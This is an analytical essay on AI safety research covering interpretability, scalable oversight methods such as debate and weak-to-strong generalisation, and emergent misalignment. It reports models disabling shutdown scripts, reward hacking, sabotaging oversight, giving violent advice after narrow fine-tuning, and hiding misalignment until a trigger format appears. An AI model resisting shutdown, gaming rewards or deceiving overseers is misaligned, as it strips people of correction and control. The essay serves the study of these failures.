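The team's study of Gemini 2.5 Pro better illustrates trying simple methods first. The model sometimes disabled a shutdown script so that it could finish a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was confused by two instructions it could not both follow, although it had looked like an AI protecting itself. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. They needed no access to the model's activations. Palisade, another group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex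 models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction, so confusion doesn't explain every such case.

### How a proxy can drift

Performance on a proxy task can improve without bringing researchers closer to the real goal, as happened with reconstruction error. The Google DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes something like "I should lie now". The detector could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss every strategic lie. The team proposes to keep checking the task against the North Star and to replace it when the two diverge. But researchers have to notice the divergence, and they may be reluctant to look for it once their results are good. Barez and colleagues list "the proxy fidelity problem" among the field's open problems.

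Some proxies will also go out of date. One commenter on the team's post gave the example of prefill attacks, in which researchers write the beginning of a model's answer to get it to reveal something. These work well on current models, which don't detect them. A more capable model might detect them, so a comparison made today could favour the wrong method. The commenter would rather train models to have the awkward properties expected of future ones. Nanda's team accepts such artificial models for testing a specific prediction but thinks they are often too contrived for open-ended exploration, and neither side can settle the question until the future models arrive.

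A commenter whom others call Richard worried that the purpose could drift too. Stopping models from behaving differently in tests could be a step towards fixing them, but it could also turn into producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders that there is a problem. He also objected more broadly to choosing research by its expected payoff within about ten years, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would make possible. Another participant replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. Examples like Newton can't settle the argument, because there is no record of how many people followed their curiosity and found nothing. The team concedes that some of the field should do undirected work, but its members disagree about how much.

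### The case for complete understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the older goal that same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which he described as his personal opinion. He compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment provides a little information, and the resulting picture may be wrong. A proper debugger reveals many mistaken assumptions at once. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to foresee when it will stop working, which matters if future systems are very different from today's.

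Gao argues that ambitious work does get feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with the ones their explanations predict and see whether the model performs worse. They can also remove everything outside a proposed circuit and see whether the model still shows the behaviour. Every method currently scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so he measures progress by how strict a test researchers can pass.

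His main evidence is a comparison of circuits. In 2022 researchers explained a simple language behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in all. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and they test the circuit somewhat more strictly. But they trained new models with very few connections to do this, whereas the 2022 circuit came from an existing model. Gao acknowledges the difference and expects the techniques can be extended. Until someone does that, the comparison shows that researchers can make a network easier to understand, but not that they can understand the ones companies deploy.

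One reader objected that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and saw little reason to call "full understanding" ambitious if it meant something weaker, such as more reliable answers than other methods give. Another reader had a better argument for Gao's side. If developers correct a model using a signal from a quick probe of its internals, they create pressure for the model to hide what the probe detects. Deeper understanding might let them repair the cause instead. A quick probe may not make that possible, although nobody has yet shown that the ambitious programme can.

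Anthropic does both kinds of work. Lindsey's group audits new models, and the company also pursues circuit tracing. Gao counts circuit tracing as part of the ambitious programme and says it gives up some rigour so that it can be applied to the largest models.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, had answered a wider group of critics in August, before Google DeepMind published its new strategy. He argues that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks ought to be easier to understand because people designed them and can inspect every part. Some critics say interpretability never improves a model, and he replies that the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for another type of language model. He also counts free-form analysis of how networks behave as interpretability, which makes his claim easier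 to defend. But almost any careful study of a model would fit so broad a definition, so successes under it are weak evidence for circuits or dictionaries.

Potts is less confident about safety and says he still has no success story to point to. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed it in the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a responsible circuit. If his own livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would spend heavily on behavioural tests and invest in interpretability over the long term, for when those tests begin to fail. The Sonnet 4.5 audit looks like the start of such a case, since a behavioural test failed and work on the model's activations helped. But Google DeepMind classifies that audit as a use of model internals, not interpretability,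 because the researchers controlled the model without explaining it.

### A lost tool or a lost core

Lakatos would ask whether these researchers changed only the protective belt or gave up the hard core. That depends on which assumption counts as the core. If the core is the claim that features correspond to directions in a model's activations, the negative results did little to weaken it, because the linear probe that detected harmful requests almost perfectly was itself a direction. The sparse autoencoder would then belong to the protective belt, and researchers could replace it without giving up the core.

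But many people hoped for one dictionary containing the concepts the model really uses, from which they could eventually reconstruct the whole computation. Smith and colleagues now say it is unclear whether such "true concepts" even exist. Google DeepMind's team later described networks as having some clear structure and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. The team says that, strictly speaking, it is giving up on complete reverse-engineering, so it has lost a goal as well as a tool. Gao has kept the goal but changed the method, training networks whose circuits are simpler to begin with.

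By Lakatos's standard of new predictions that come true, the autoencoders' record is mixed. The prediction that sparse probes would work better on unfamiliar data failed, and later designs reduced the reconstruction error without clearly improving the probes, which resembles a degenerating programme. But researchers using autoencoders to study hallucination unexpectedly found latents that seemed to track whether a model could recall facts about a person or thing. Adjusting these latents made the model invent answers where it had previously responded that it didn't know, or respond that it didn't know the answers to simple questions. Nobody had designed the method to find this, and the intervention could have failed. A funder in 2025 could reasonably have cut spending on new designs while continuing to pay for exploration with existing ones.

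*Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), an entry in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, treats the new approach as a separate agenda from reverse-engineering, with an estimated 30 to 60 full-time staff. By the review's criteria of methods, aims and people, the case for a separate entry is only moderate. Many of the people are the same, they still use probes, steering and sometimes autoencoders, and the final aim is still for advanced AI to turn out well. The Google DeepMind team says its work is now broader than mechanistic interpretability, but considers the label unimportant. The team used to study a model's internals in order to understand it. Its work now also includes using internals without seeking understanding, such as steering a model without explaining it, and seeking understanding without using internals, such as explaining a model from its written reasoning.

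The stronger reason to separate the two agendas is that different evidence would count against each. If someone proved that no large network can be completely reverse-engineered, Gao's programme would lose its goal, but pragmatic researchers could continue the same projects. If simple prompting beat work on model internals at every safety task, the pragmatic researchers should, by their own rules, switch to prompting. Gao could continue, because he never promised that his approach would outperform others on today's models.

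## Scalable oversight: one problem with several methods

The methods of scalable oversight depend on different assumptions, as pragmatic and ambitious interpretability do, so evidence against one method may not count against another. Researchers working on these methods share the problem of supervising AI on work that people cannot easily check, but that problem has changed since 2016.

### How the meaning changed

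In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors used "scalable oversight" to name the problem that supervisors have too little time to evaluate an AI's work thoroughly. Their example was an office-cleaning robot. The best measure of its work might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can do that for every training example. Developers have to use quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot that learns from those may hide the mess under a rug.

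The paper's proposals were mostly ways to learn more from a few good evaluations. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In the semi-supervised version, it sees its reward for only some of its attempts, although researchers judge it on all of them. The paper suggested starting with simple tasks such as balancing a pole, showing the reward on a random 10 per cent of attempts, and checking whether the system still learned nearly as fast.

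The user in this example can tell whether an office is clean. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) instead defines the problem as supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. Giving supervisors more time does not help if they cannot follow the work. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) uses both meanings on one page, treating scalable oversight as a question of data efficiency for today's systems and of safety for systems intelligent enough to deceive us.

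The older problem remains. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes both definitions and says its authors know of no literature on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments of AI systems that do AI research. A person might understand any one of those experiments but not have time to read them all. If the paper is right, researchers still use the 2016 name but have not studied part of the problem it originally described.

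### Four methods and their assumptions

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification. A person receives a question that is too hard for her to answer directly, such as which of two transit plans is better for a city. She divides it into smaller questions about cost, usefulness and risk, gives each one to a copy of the current model, and combines the answers. The developers then train the model to predict her combined answer from the original question alone. The improved copies help her answer harder questions in the next round.

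The method assumes that a person coordinating several copies of the model does at least slightly better than one copy alone. A small improvement is enough because later rounds build on it. Christiano and colleagues tested the training process on five artificial tasks. In one, the model had to work out where an item ends up after a fixed shuffle of 64 items is repeated many times. A question about 20 shuffles divides into two questions about ten. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, and it needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to divide a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of answers. But Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment did not test whether people can divide real problems, because a hand-written program did the dividing.

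*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AI systems to win a debate against each other. Both answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which said the most useful true things. If a traveller asks where to go on holiday, one system might say Alaska and the other Bali. The first then says that her passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller doesn't have to think of the passport problem or the solution herself.

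The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues explain why short debates could then settle very large questions. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below about a billion, and how many of them are in the lower half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. They divide that half again, and after about 30 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. In theory, debate lets a judge who can make only quick checks settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Without debate, the same judge could settle only problems whose answers are quick to check.

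This result assumes perfect debaters, and Irving and colleagues call it an analogy. Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits and a simple program as the judge. Two systems argued for different digits by revealing pixels. When the judge saw six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not invent one, and Irving and colleagues say debate works only if debaters cannot fake the evidence they reveal.

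Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues set out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), uses simpler AI systems to help people evaluate more capable ones. To train a system to write a fantasy novel without help, a person would have to read and judge every draft. An AI assistant could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. The person first trains the assistant on tasks she can judge, then uses it to evaluate the novel-writing system. That system could in turn help her evaluate something harder.

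This method assumes that evaluating work is easier than producing it. It also requires the person and her assistants to examine every aspect that matters, because the new system may do anything with an aspect they neglect. Leike and colleagues call their method a kind of iterated amplification and leave open whether the assistants' small mistakes grow into larger ones in later systems.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a strong model on a weaker supervisor's answers, including its mistakes, and tested whether the strong model would outperform the supervisor. They reasoned that a model able to write complicated code probably already knows whether the code does what the user asked, so the supervisor would only have to show it which task to do. The method assumes that the strong model already has the relevant knowledge and will use it instead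 of copying the supervisor's errors.

### Conflicting classifications

Reviewers disagree about whether these methods belong together.

| Classification | Place of scalable oversight | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | One of several safety problems | Semi-supervised and hierarchical reinforcement learning; learning from hints and overall statistics |
| Bowman and colleagues | A problem for experiments | Conversation with a model, debate, a one-debater variant called market-making, self-critique, amplification, recursive reward modelling |
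| A taxonomy posted on LessWrong in 2025 | A heading | Debate, amplification, recursive reward modelling, weak-to-strong generalisation |
| The Shallow Review of 2025 | No entry | Debate and weak-to-strong generalisation, as separate agendas |

The LessWrong taxonomy groups the methods by the problem they address, while the Shallow Review groups agendas mainly by type of solution. The review puts its separate entries for debate and weak-to-strong generalisation under a common heading, "Make AI solve it", so readers can see that they are related. But a reader counting agendas would find one in the taxonomy and at least two in the review, for much the same papers.

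Burns and colleagues distinguish their work on weak-to-strong generalisation from scalable oversight. They describe scalable oversight as improving people's ability to supervise models, whereas they want models to behave well even where people cannot supervise reliably. The taxonomy nevertheless classes their work as scalable oversight. That is defensible if the term names the problem of overseeing systems that people cannot judge, which both approaches address, but not if it names one approach to that problem.

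The supervisor can also be an AI system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes scalable oversight as work on enabling less capable systems to oversee more capable ones.

### Testing supervision in advance

Researchers can tell whether supervision worked only if they know the right answers. For the systems that worry them most, there may be nobody who knows those answers, and in 2022 no system was broadly more capable than people. Researchers therefore needed to create an artificial gap between a supervisor and a system, in a setting where someone else could check the result.

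In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment called sandwiching, in which the model's abilities lie between those of ordinary people and experts. For instance, people with no medical training might try to get reliable medical advice from a language model trained on a lot of medical research and misinformation. They are not allowed to consult a doctor or a medical book. When they think they have succeeded, doctors examine the advice. If a method lets non-experts succeed at the first attempt on many such tasks, that is some reason to trust it on tasks where no expert exists.

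Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions, either from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, or from QuALITY, a collection of questions about short stories. The stories were about 5,000 words long, and a five-minute limit kept participants from reading them in full. Participants could chat with a language model that often made mistakes.

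| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model alone, with its best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

A person with the model did about ten percentage points better than the model alone and 18 to 28 points better than a person alone, which is encouraging for such a basic method. Participants learned to trust the model's facts, distrust its arithmetic, and restart the conversation to check whether it gave the same answer.

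The experiment was also easier than real supervision because participants saw the correct answer after every question and could learn which strategies worked. A supervisor of a more capable system would get no such help. Bowman and colleagues removed the best participant from each group of five, because both had outperformed the model without its help. Sandwiching requires people who know less than the model, so this was reasonable, but with so few participants it may have affected the result. The four remaining people were wrong on 19 per cent of the exam questions they answered with the highest joint confidence the scale allowed, which is too often for a supervisor to be trusted with high-stakes decisions.

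### Judging debates

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) recounts that in early tests on QuALITY questions, debates with one or two turns per side did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports better results with language models as debaters. Only the debaters, not the judge, could read the story. Each debater argued for one of two answers over three rounds, and a program marked which quotations came from the text.

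Human judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60 per cent of the time. When judges could question a single model that argued for one answer, which was wrong in half the cases, accuracy was 78 per cent. With debate it was 88 per cent. Language models acting as judges scored 48, 54 and 76 per cent in the same three conditions.

To make arguments more persuasive, Khan and colleagues generated up to 16 versions of each and kept the one that another model found most convincing. Their most useful finding was that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, because the improvement helped the side with the correct answer more, while more persuasive single advisers made judges less accurate. This fits the idea that lies are easier to refute than to defend, at least for questions about short stories. Letting the judge question the debaters made no difference to accuracy.

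The comparison is rather harsh on the single adviser, though, since few people would use one that is wrong half the time. Someone who simply believed an adviser that was right 90 per cent of the time would do slightly better than the judges did with debate. Debate is more valuable when nobody knows how reliable the adviser is, or when it may be lying about the questions that matter most.

The results also depend on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer was true. Many important disputes have no text that settles them. The debaters had also been trained in a way that tends to make models honest, so the experiment provides little evidence about models that have learned to deceive.

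### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues replaced the human supervisor with a small model. They trained it on correct answers and had it label new examples, then trained a large model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers. Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes as

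PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

where "weak" is the small model's score, "weak-to-strong" is the score of the large model trained on its labels, and "strong ceiling" is the score of the large model trained on correct answers. Suppose these are 60, 75 and 90 per cent. The large model has recovered 15 of a possible 30 points, so PGR is 0.5. If it had only copied its supervisor, PGR would be 0.

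Very different results can have the same PGR. Scores of 88, 89 and 90 per cent also give 0.5, but here the large model is one point below its ceiling rather than 15. Researchers also need correct answers to calculate the ceiling, so they can compute PGR in an experiment but not for a system whose work nobody can check.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. On 22 language data sets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2, a much older model. When the gap between the two models was largest, median recovery was about 25 per cent, but an extra training term that rewarded the large model for confidence in its own answers raised this to nearly 80 per cent. On chess puzzles, recovery was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40 per cent when the two models were closer in size.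 The third task, predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, is the closest to how companies train assistants, and it had the worst result, with recovery usually about 10 per cent.

These numbers are hard to extrapolate to larger gaps. Recovery increased with the size of the large model on the language tasks but decreased on chess. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that recovery fell steadily as the gap widened in an image-recognition test.

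Burns and colleagues also explain why their experiment may be too easy. GPT-4's training text contained many examples of people doing these tasks well, but there may be no such examples of superhuman work. Larger models also copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, but this trend may not continue. A future model will probably know a great deal about how people think, and could find a person's mistakes much easier to copy than GPT-4 found a small model's.

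Each of these experiments weakens the supervisor in a different way. Bowman's participants lacked knowledge or time, Khan's judges lacked the text, and Burns's supervisors lacked ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls simulating the gap between supervisor and system the core difficulty of debate experiments. A judge who cannot see the text lacks only information, while a person judging a superhuman system may also reason less well than the system does. A less capable model may be too weak to follow the debate, which would make its verdicts mostly noise. A method that worked with all these kinds of weakness would deserve more confidence than one that worked with a single kind.

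### Arguments with no visible flaw

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported on debates between people, mostly about simple but counterintuitive physics questions. The debates exposed the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can make a long argument containing an error that neither side can find. The opponent may know the conclusion is false but can only guess which step is wrong, so the debate never reaches a claim the judge can check.

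For example, an argument might have 100 necessary steps, each with a 99 per cent chance of being true. If the chances are independent, the conclusion has only a 37 per cent chance of following (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The opponent can point this out, but the honest side may sometimes need a long argument too, so the judge would hear the same objection to sound and unsound arguments. Under the original proposal, she could treat an unrefuted argument as reliable, but this problem removes her reason to do so.

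Alice's false count of the primes does not have this weakness, because Bob can recount each half and find the error. Irving and colleagues assumed perfect debaters, who can always find such errors. Real systems have limited computing power, and refuting a lie may take far more of it than telling one.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues replied in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. One system, the prover, divides its case into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns each claim a probability, so it no longer has to find the false one. They showed that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent. The most important assumption is stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not change the conclusion much. The 100-step argument is not stable, because lowering the probability of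 each step from 100 to 99 per cent lowers the probability of the conclusion from 100 to 37 per cent.

This is progress on the theory, but it doesn't establish how often true and important conclusions have stable arguments, which is an empirical question. If many depend on long chains of reasoning, the protocol will not help with them. Theorists have continued to work on debate, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) cites both this protocol and a 2026 paper by some of the same people on how efficiently debate uses its resources.

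### How oversight scales

An oversight method that works across a small capability gap may fail across a large one. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Engels and colleagues investigated in 2025 how the chance of successful oversight depends on the capability gap between the overseer and a model that may be misaligned. Their work also concerns nested oversight, in which each system supervises one slightly more capable than itself.

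Nesting replaces one large gap with several small ones, but the failures add up. If each of five steps succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and failures are independent, the whole chain succeeds 59 per cent of the time. For the chain to reach 95 per cent, each step would need to succeed about 99 per cent of the time. Leike and colleagues had raised the same question when they asked whether errors accumulate in recursive reward modelling. Burns and colleagues tried a similar chain by putting two models of intermediate size between the weakest and the strongest. It clearly helped on chess, but only slightly on language tasks and not at all on predicting people's preferences.

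Assessments from 2026 are cautious. The Singapore document warns that giving overseers more computing power, or having capable systems debate, might not work for superhuman systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading company using a scalable oversight protocol in production, though companies may use methods they have not described. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) compares debate and recursive reward modelling with process reward models, which score each step of a system's reasoning. It finds process reward models most promising for mathematics, where people can often check a single step, and concludes that it is too early to rank the three methods for AI agents in real use.

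### Whether one failure counts against the rest

Scalable oversight could easily count as one agenda by the Shallow Review's loose standard of similar methods, aims or people. Its methods share an aim, and the same people worked on several of them. Christiano and Amodei helped write the 2016 paper and the original papers on amplification and debate, and Leike worked on both recursive reward modelling and weak-to-strong generalisation.

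The case is weaker by Lakatos's standard, because the four methods share no core assumptions. Amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling are still closely related, since each replaces a judgement that a person cannot make with smaller ones that she can. Weak-to-strong generalisation instead trains the model on the person's poor judgements and relies on it to make better ones.

So failures should spread more easily among debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling than from them to weak-to-strong generalisation. Researchers found the obfuscated-arguments problem through debate, but it also threatens amplification, because a person may combine plausible answers without anyone being able to find the false one. It does not directly affect weak-to-strong generalisation, which doesn't require anyone to follow an argument. Weak-to-strong generalisation's poor results on predicting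 people's preferences are no evidence against debate. If anything, they make it more important to improve the supervision itself. A funder who supports debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling therefore spreads risk less than one who supports three methods that fail independently.

Scalable oversight is most accurately described as a problem that one family of related methods and at least one separate agenda address. If all four methods failed, people would still need some way to supervise systems they could not judge. *Safetywashing* (2024) lists "dubious intuitive arguments" on both sides, including the complaint that scalable oversight is too broad because it amounts to getting superhuman AI to do what we want. The complaint is fair if researchers use the name to claim progress without saying which assumption they tested. Bowman and colleagues, for example, showed that sandwiching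 experiments are feasible, which helps everyone who works on the problem. But their participants only chatted with a model, so their improved scores are not evidence that lies are harder to defend than to refute.

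## Emergent misalignment: an agenda that grew from one experiment

Research on emergent misalignment started from a surprising experimental result, whereas researchers on scalable oversight started from a problem and then looked for experiments. In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on a narrow coding task, and that the model then gave hostile and dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code. Experts who were surveyed had failed to predict this, according to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. By the end of the year the Shallow Review listed emergent misalignment as a separate agenda.

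### The founding experiment

Betley's group trained the model on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not mention the flaws. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) report in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and argued for wiping out humanity. ARI's *AI Safety Research Highlights of 2025* (2025) adds that the model glorified Nazis and recommended murder as a solution to marital problems.

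The group also trained models on secure code, and these did not become misaligned. In another comparison, it kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed examples for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment then disappeared, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The code was nearly identical with both kinds of request, so the intent behind it seemed to matter more than the flaws.

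To measure the effect, the group had another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, at least 50 for coherence. The rate of misaligned answers was 20 per cent on eight selected questions but 6 per cent on 48 questions that the group had registered in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the group chose the eight afterwards for "showcasing interesting behavior". The 6 per cent is therefore the better guide to how far the misalignment spread, but many later studies used the eight questions.

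### A recipe to copy and vary

The experiment became an exemplar in Kuhn's sense, a concrete piece of work that others copy and vary. A researcher fine-tunes a model on narrow bad data, asks it a few unrelated questions, has another model score the answers, and compares the scores with those of a model trained on matched harmless data. Other researchers can change one step and keep the rest. The experiment doesn't fit Kuhn's idea perfectly, because his exemplars are solved problems and nobody had explained this result.

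Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues made the recipe smaller and cleaner in 2025. They trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports, and published the resulting models for others to study. They also showed that a very small change to a model was enough. Their smallest version left the original weights alone and trained a rank-1 adapter, which changes a table of weights W to

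W + baᵀ

where a and b are single lists of numbers. If W has 5,120 rows and columns, the adapter has 10,240 numbers to train, compared with about 26 million in W. This gave later researchers much less to search through for the cause.

The cleaner version of the experiment, which uses bad advice instead of insecure code, may also test something different. A forum critic called peter johnson 1 argued that bad medical advice is much closer to bad relationship advice than insecure code is, and that the original generalization from insecure code is hard to reproduce. Later results largely support the second point. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the insecure-code result on GPT-4o, but of the 12 open models they trained twice, only 2 became misaligned both times, and those 2 each had more than 200 billion weights. Domingues and colleagues trained eight smaller open models on insecure code and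 found an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions. Researchers have replicated broad misalignment from bad advice many times, but the original insecure-code result is much less general.

The recipe is now also a test case for other research. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used risky financial data to raise the misalignment rate of a Llama model from 0 to 40.7 per cent, then tested whether steering the model towards honesty would reverse the increase. One steering method reduced the rate to 24.2 per cent and another to 20.8 per cent.

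### The search for a mechanism

OpenAI's researchers extended the replication and proposed an explanation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight new fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and used a model to produce right and wrong answers. In every field, training on the wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and training on the right ones did not. GPT-4o trained on the wrong answers about car maintenance suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked how to make money quickly.

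The team also trained a reasoning model with reinforcement learning that gave wrong answers higher scores, and the model became misaligned too. A score contains far less information than a written example, so the team suspected that training was strengthening something the model already had.

To look for it, they trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations and compared the activity of its 2.1 million latents before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 latents whose activity had risen most, steered the model with each, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. One of these, which they called the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed the behaviour. Google DeepMind's team still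 thought sparse autoencoders were useful for this kind of open-ended search.

Nadaf tested whether such a structure exists before the bad training begins. He ran the same answers through a 14-billion-parameter model twice, after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as cautious, so any difference in the activations came from the description. Removing the directions of these differences from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the misalignment rate from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the intervention may have blocked learning from that data altogether, not just the spread to broader misalignment.

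In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models and traced them to web documents with recurring stories about villains and domination. This suggests that a model might learn such a character from documents like these.

Other researchers explain the effect by what is easiest for a model to learn. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that a model can learn the narrow task alone, but the general solution is more stable and efficient. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different training schedules and found no convincing case of a model learning the task equally well while staying better aligned. This account is compatible with the persona explanation, since adopting a bad character could be the easy solution.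 Domingues and colleagues complain that researchers have supported each explanation with different code, data and models, so nobody can yet test the explanations against one another.

### From insecure code to reward hacking

Reward hacking is a more realistic cause of emergent misalignment than training on thousands of insecure programs, since no company would deliberately train its assistant that way. A model hacks its reward when it gets a high score without doing the intended task, for instance by writing a program that passes the visible tests and fails on everything else. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that misalignment had emerged from reward hacking in the company's production reinforcement learning.

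Wang and colleagues had also trained a model that hacked real coding tasks. They found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. Anthropic's study used different models and training, so the two results don't contradict each other, but it's still unclear how often ordinary reward hacking would lead to broad misalignment. Anthropic's study is still the best reason to think the effect matters outside artificial experiments.

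### Inoculation prompting

Two papers published in October 2025 under the same main title proposed a remedy. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, worked directly on emergent misalignment. They added an instruction to the training data that asked for the unwanted behaviour, then left it out when they tested the model. In a simple demonstration, all the training answers were in Spanish and capital letters. When the training data included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but often still used capitals.

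Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general habits. For emergent misalignment, they used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which greatly reduced broad misalignment from three data sets, including one about unpopular tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behaviour. The same idea could explain the result of Betley's control, in which a stated educational purpose made the insecure code unsurprising.

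Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), also in a paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, started from a different problem, which is that developers often cannot afford training signals good enough to rule out bad behaviour. They tried the method on reward hacking, sycophancy, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. When they trained a small model entirely on programs that cheated, two of their four instructions left it solving more problems correctly than before training. The method can be sensitive to wording, though. In the sycophancy test, changing "Behave" to "Respond" in "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made the instruction much less effective.

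Only part of the work on inoculation prompting came from emergent misalignment, and the rest came from work on reward hacking. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inoculation prompting* (2025) lists both parts as one agenda, which is reasonable because they use the same method. Its account of the agenda's assumptions is harder to defend. It gives about a dozen, including that models do not develop optimisers with goals of their own, that a model cannot easily deceive people without practice, and that "alignment is a superficial feature".

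The reviewers probably supplied this list, since *Inference-time* (2025), the review's entry on steering models while they run, has the same list word for word, in quotation marks. The two papers make a much narrower claim, that a training instruction can stop a model from learning a bad habit. One assumption on the list is that tuning models for what developers want will also get them to avoid what developers don't want. This fits the method badly, since Wichers and colleagues proposed inoculation because training often teaches both. The reviewers may have meant to describe the conditions under which the method would be enough to make advanced AI safe. That would be useful to record, but a reader could easily mistake it for what the researchers believe. The inoculation entry also names Alex Turner and Alex Cloud as people in the agenda, though neither wrote either paper.

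### Remedies that hide the effect

Several other remedies seemed to require little effort. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment from insecure code by training on 200 harmless examples. Schreiber and Goldstein stopped training early, which avoided misalignment in five of seven cases while the model kept at least 90 per cent of its new skill.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that a model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a question resembles its training data. They trained a model on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked it the usual test questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

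| Model | Insecure code in training data | Misaligned, usual questions | Misaligned, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

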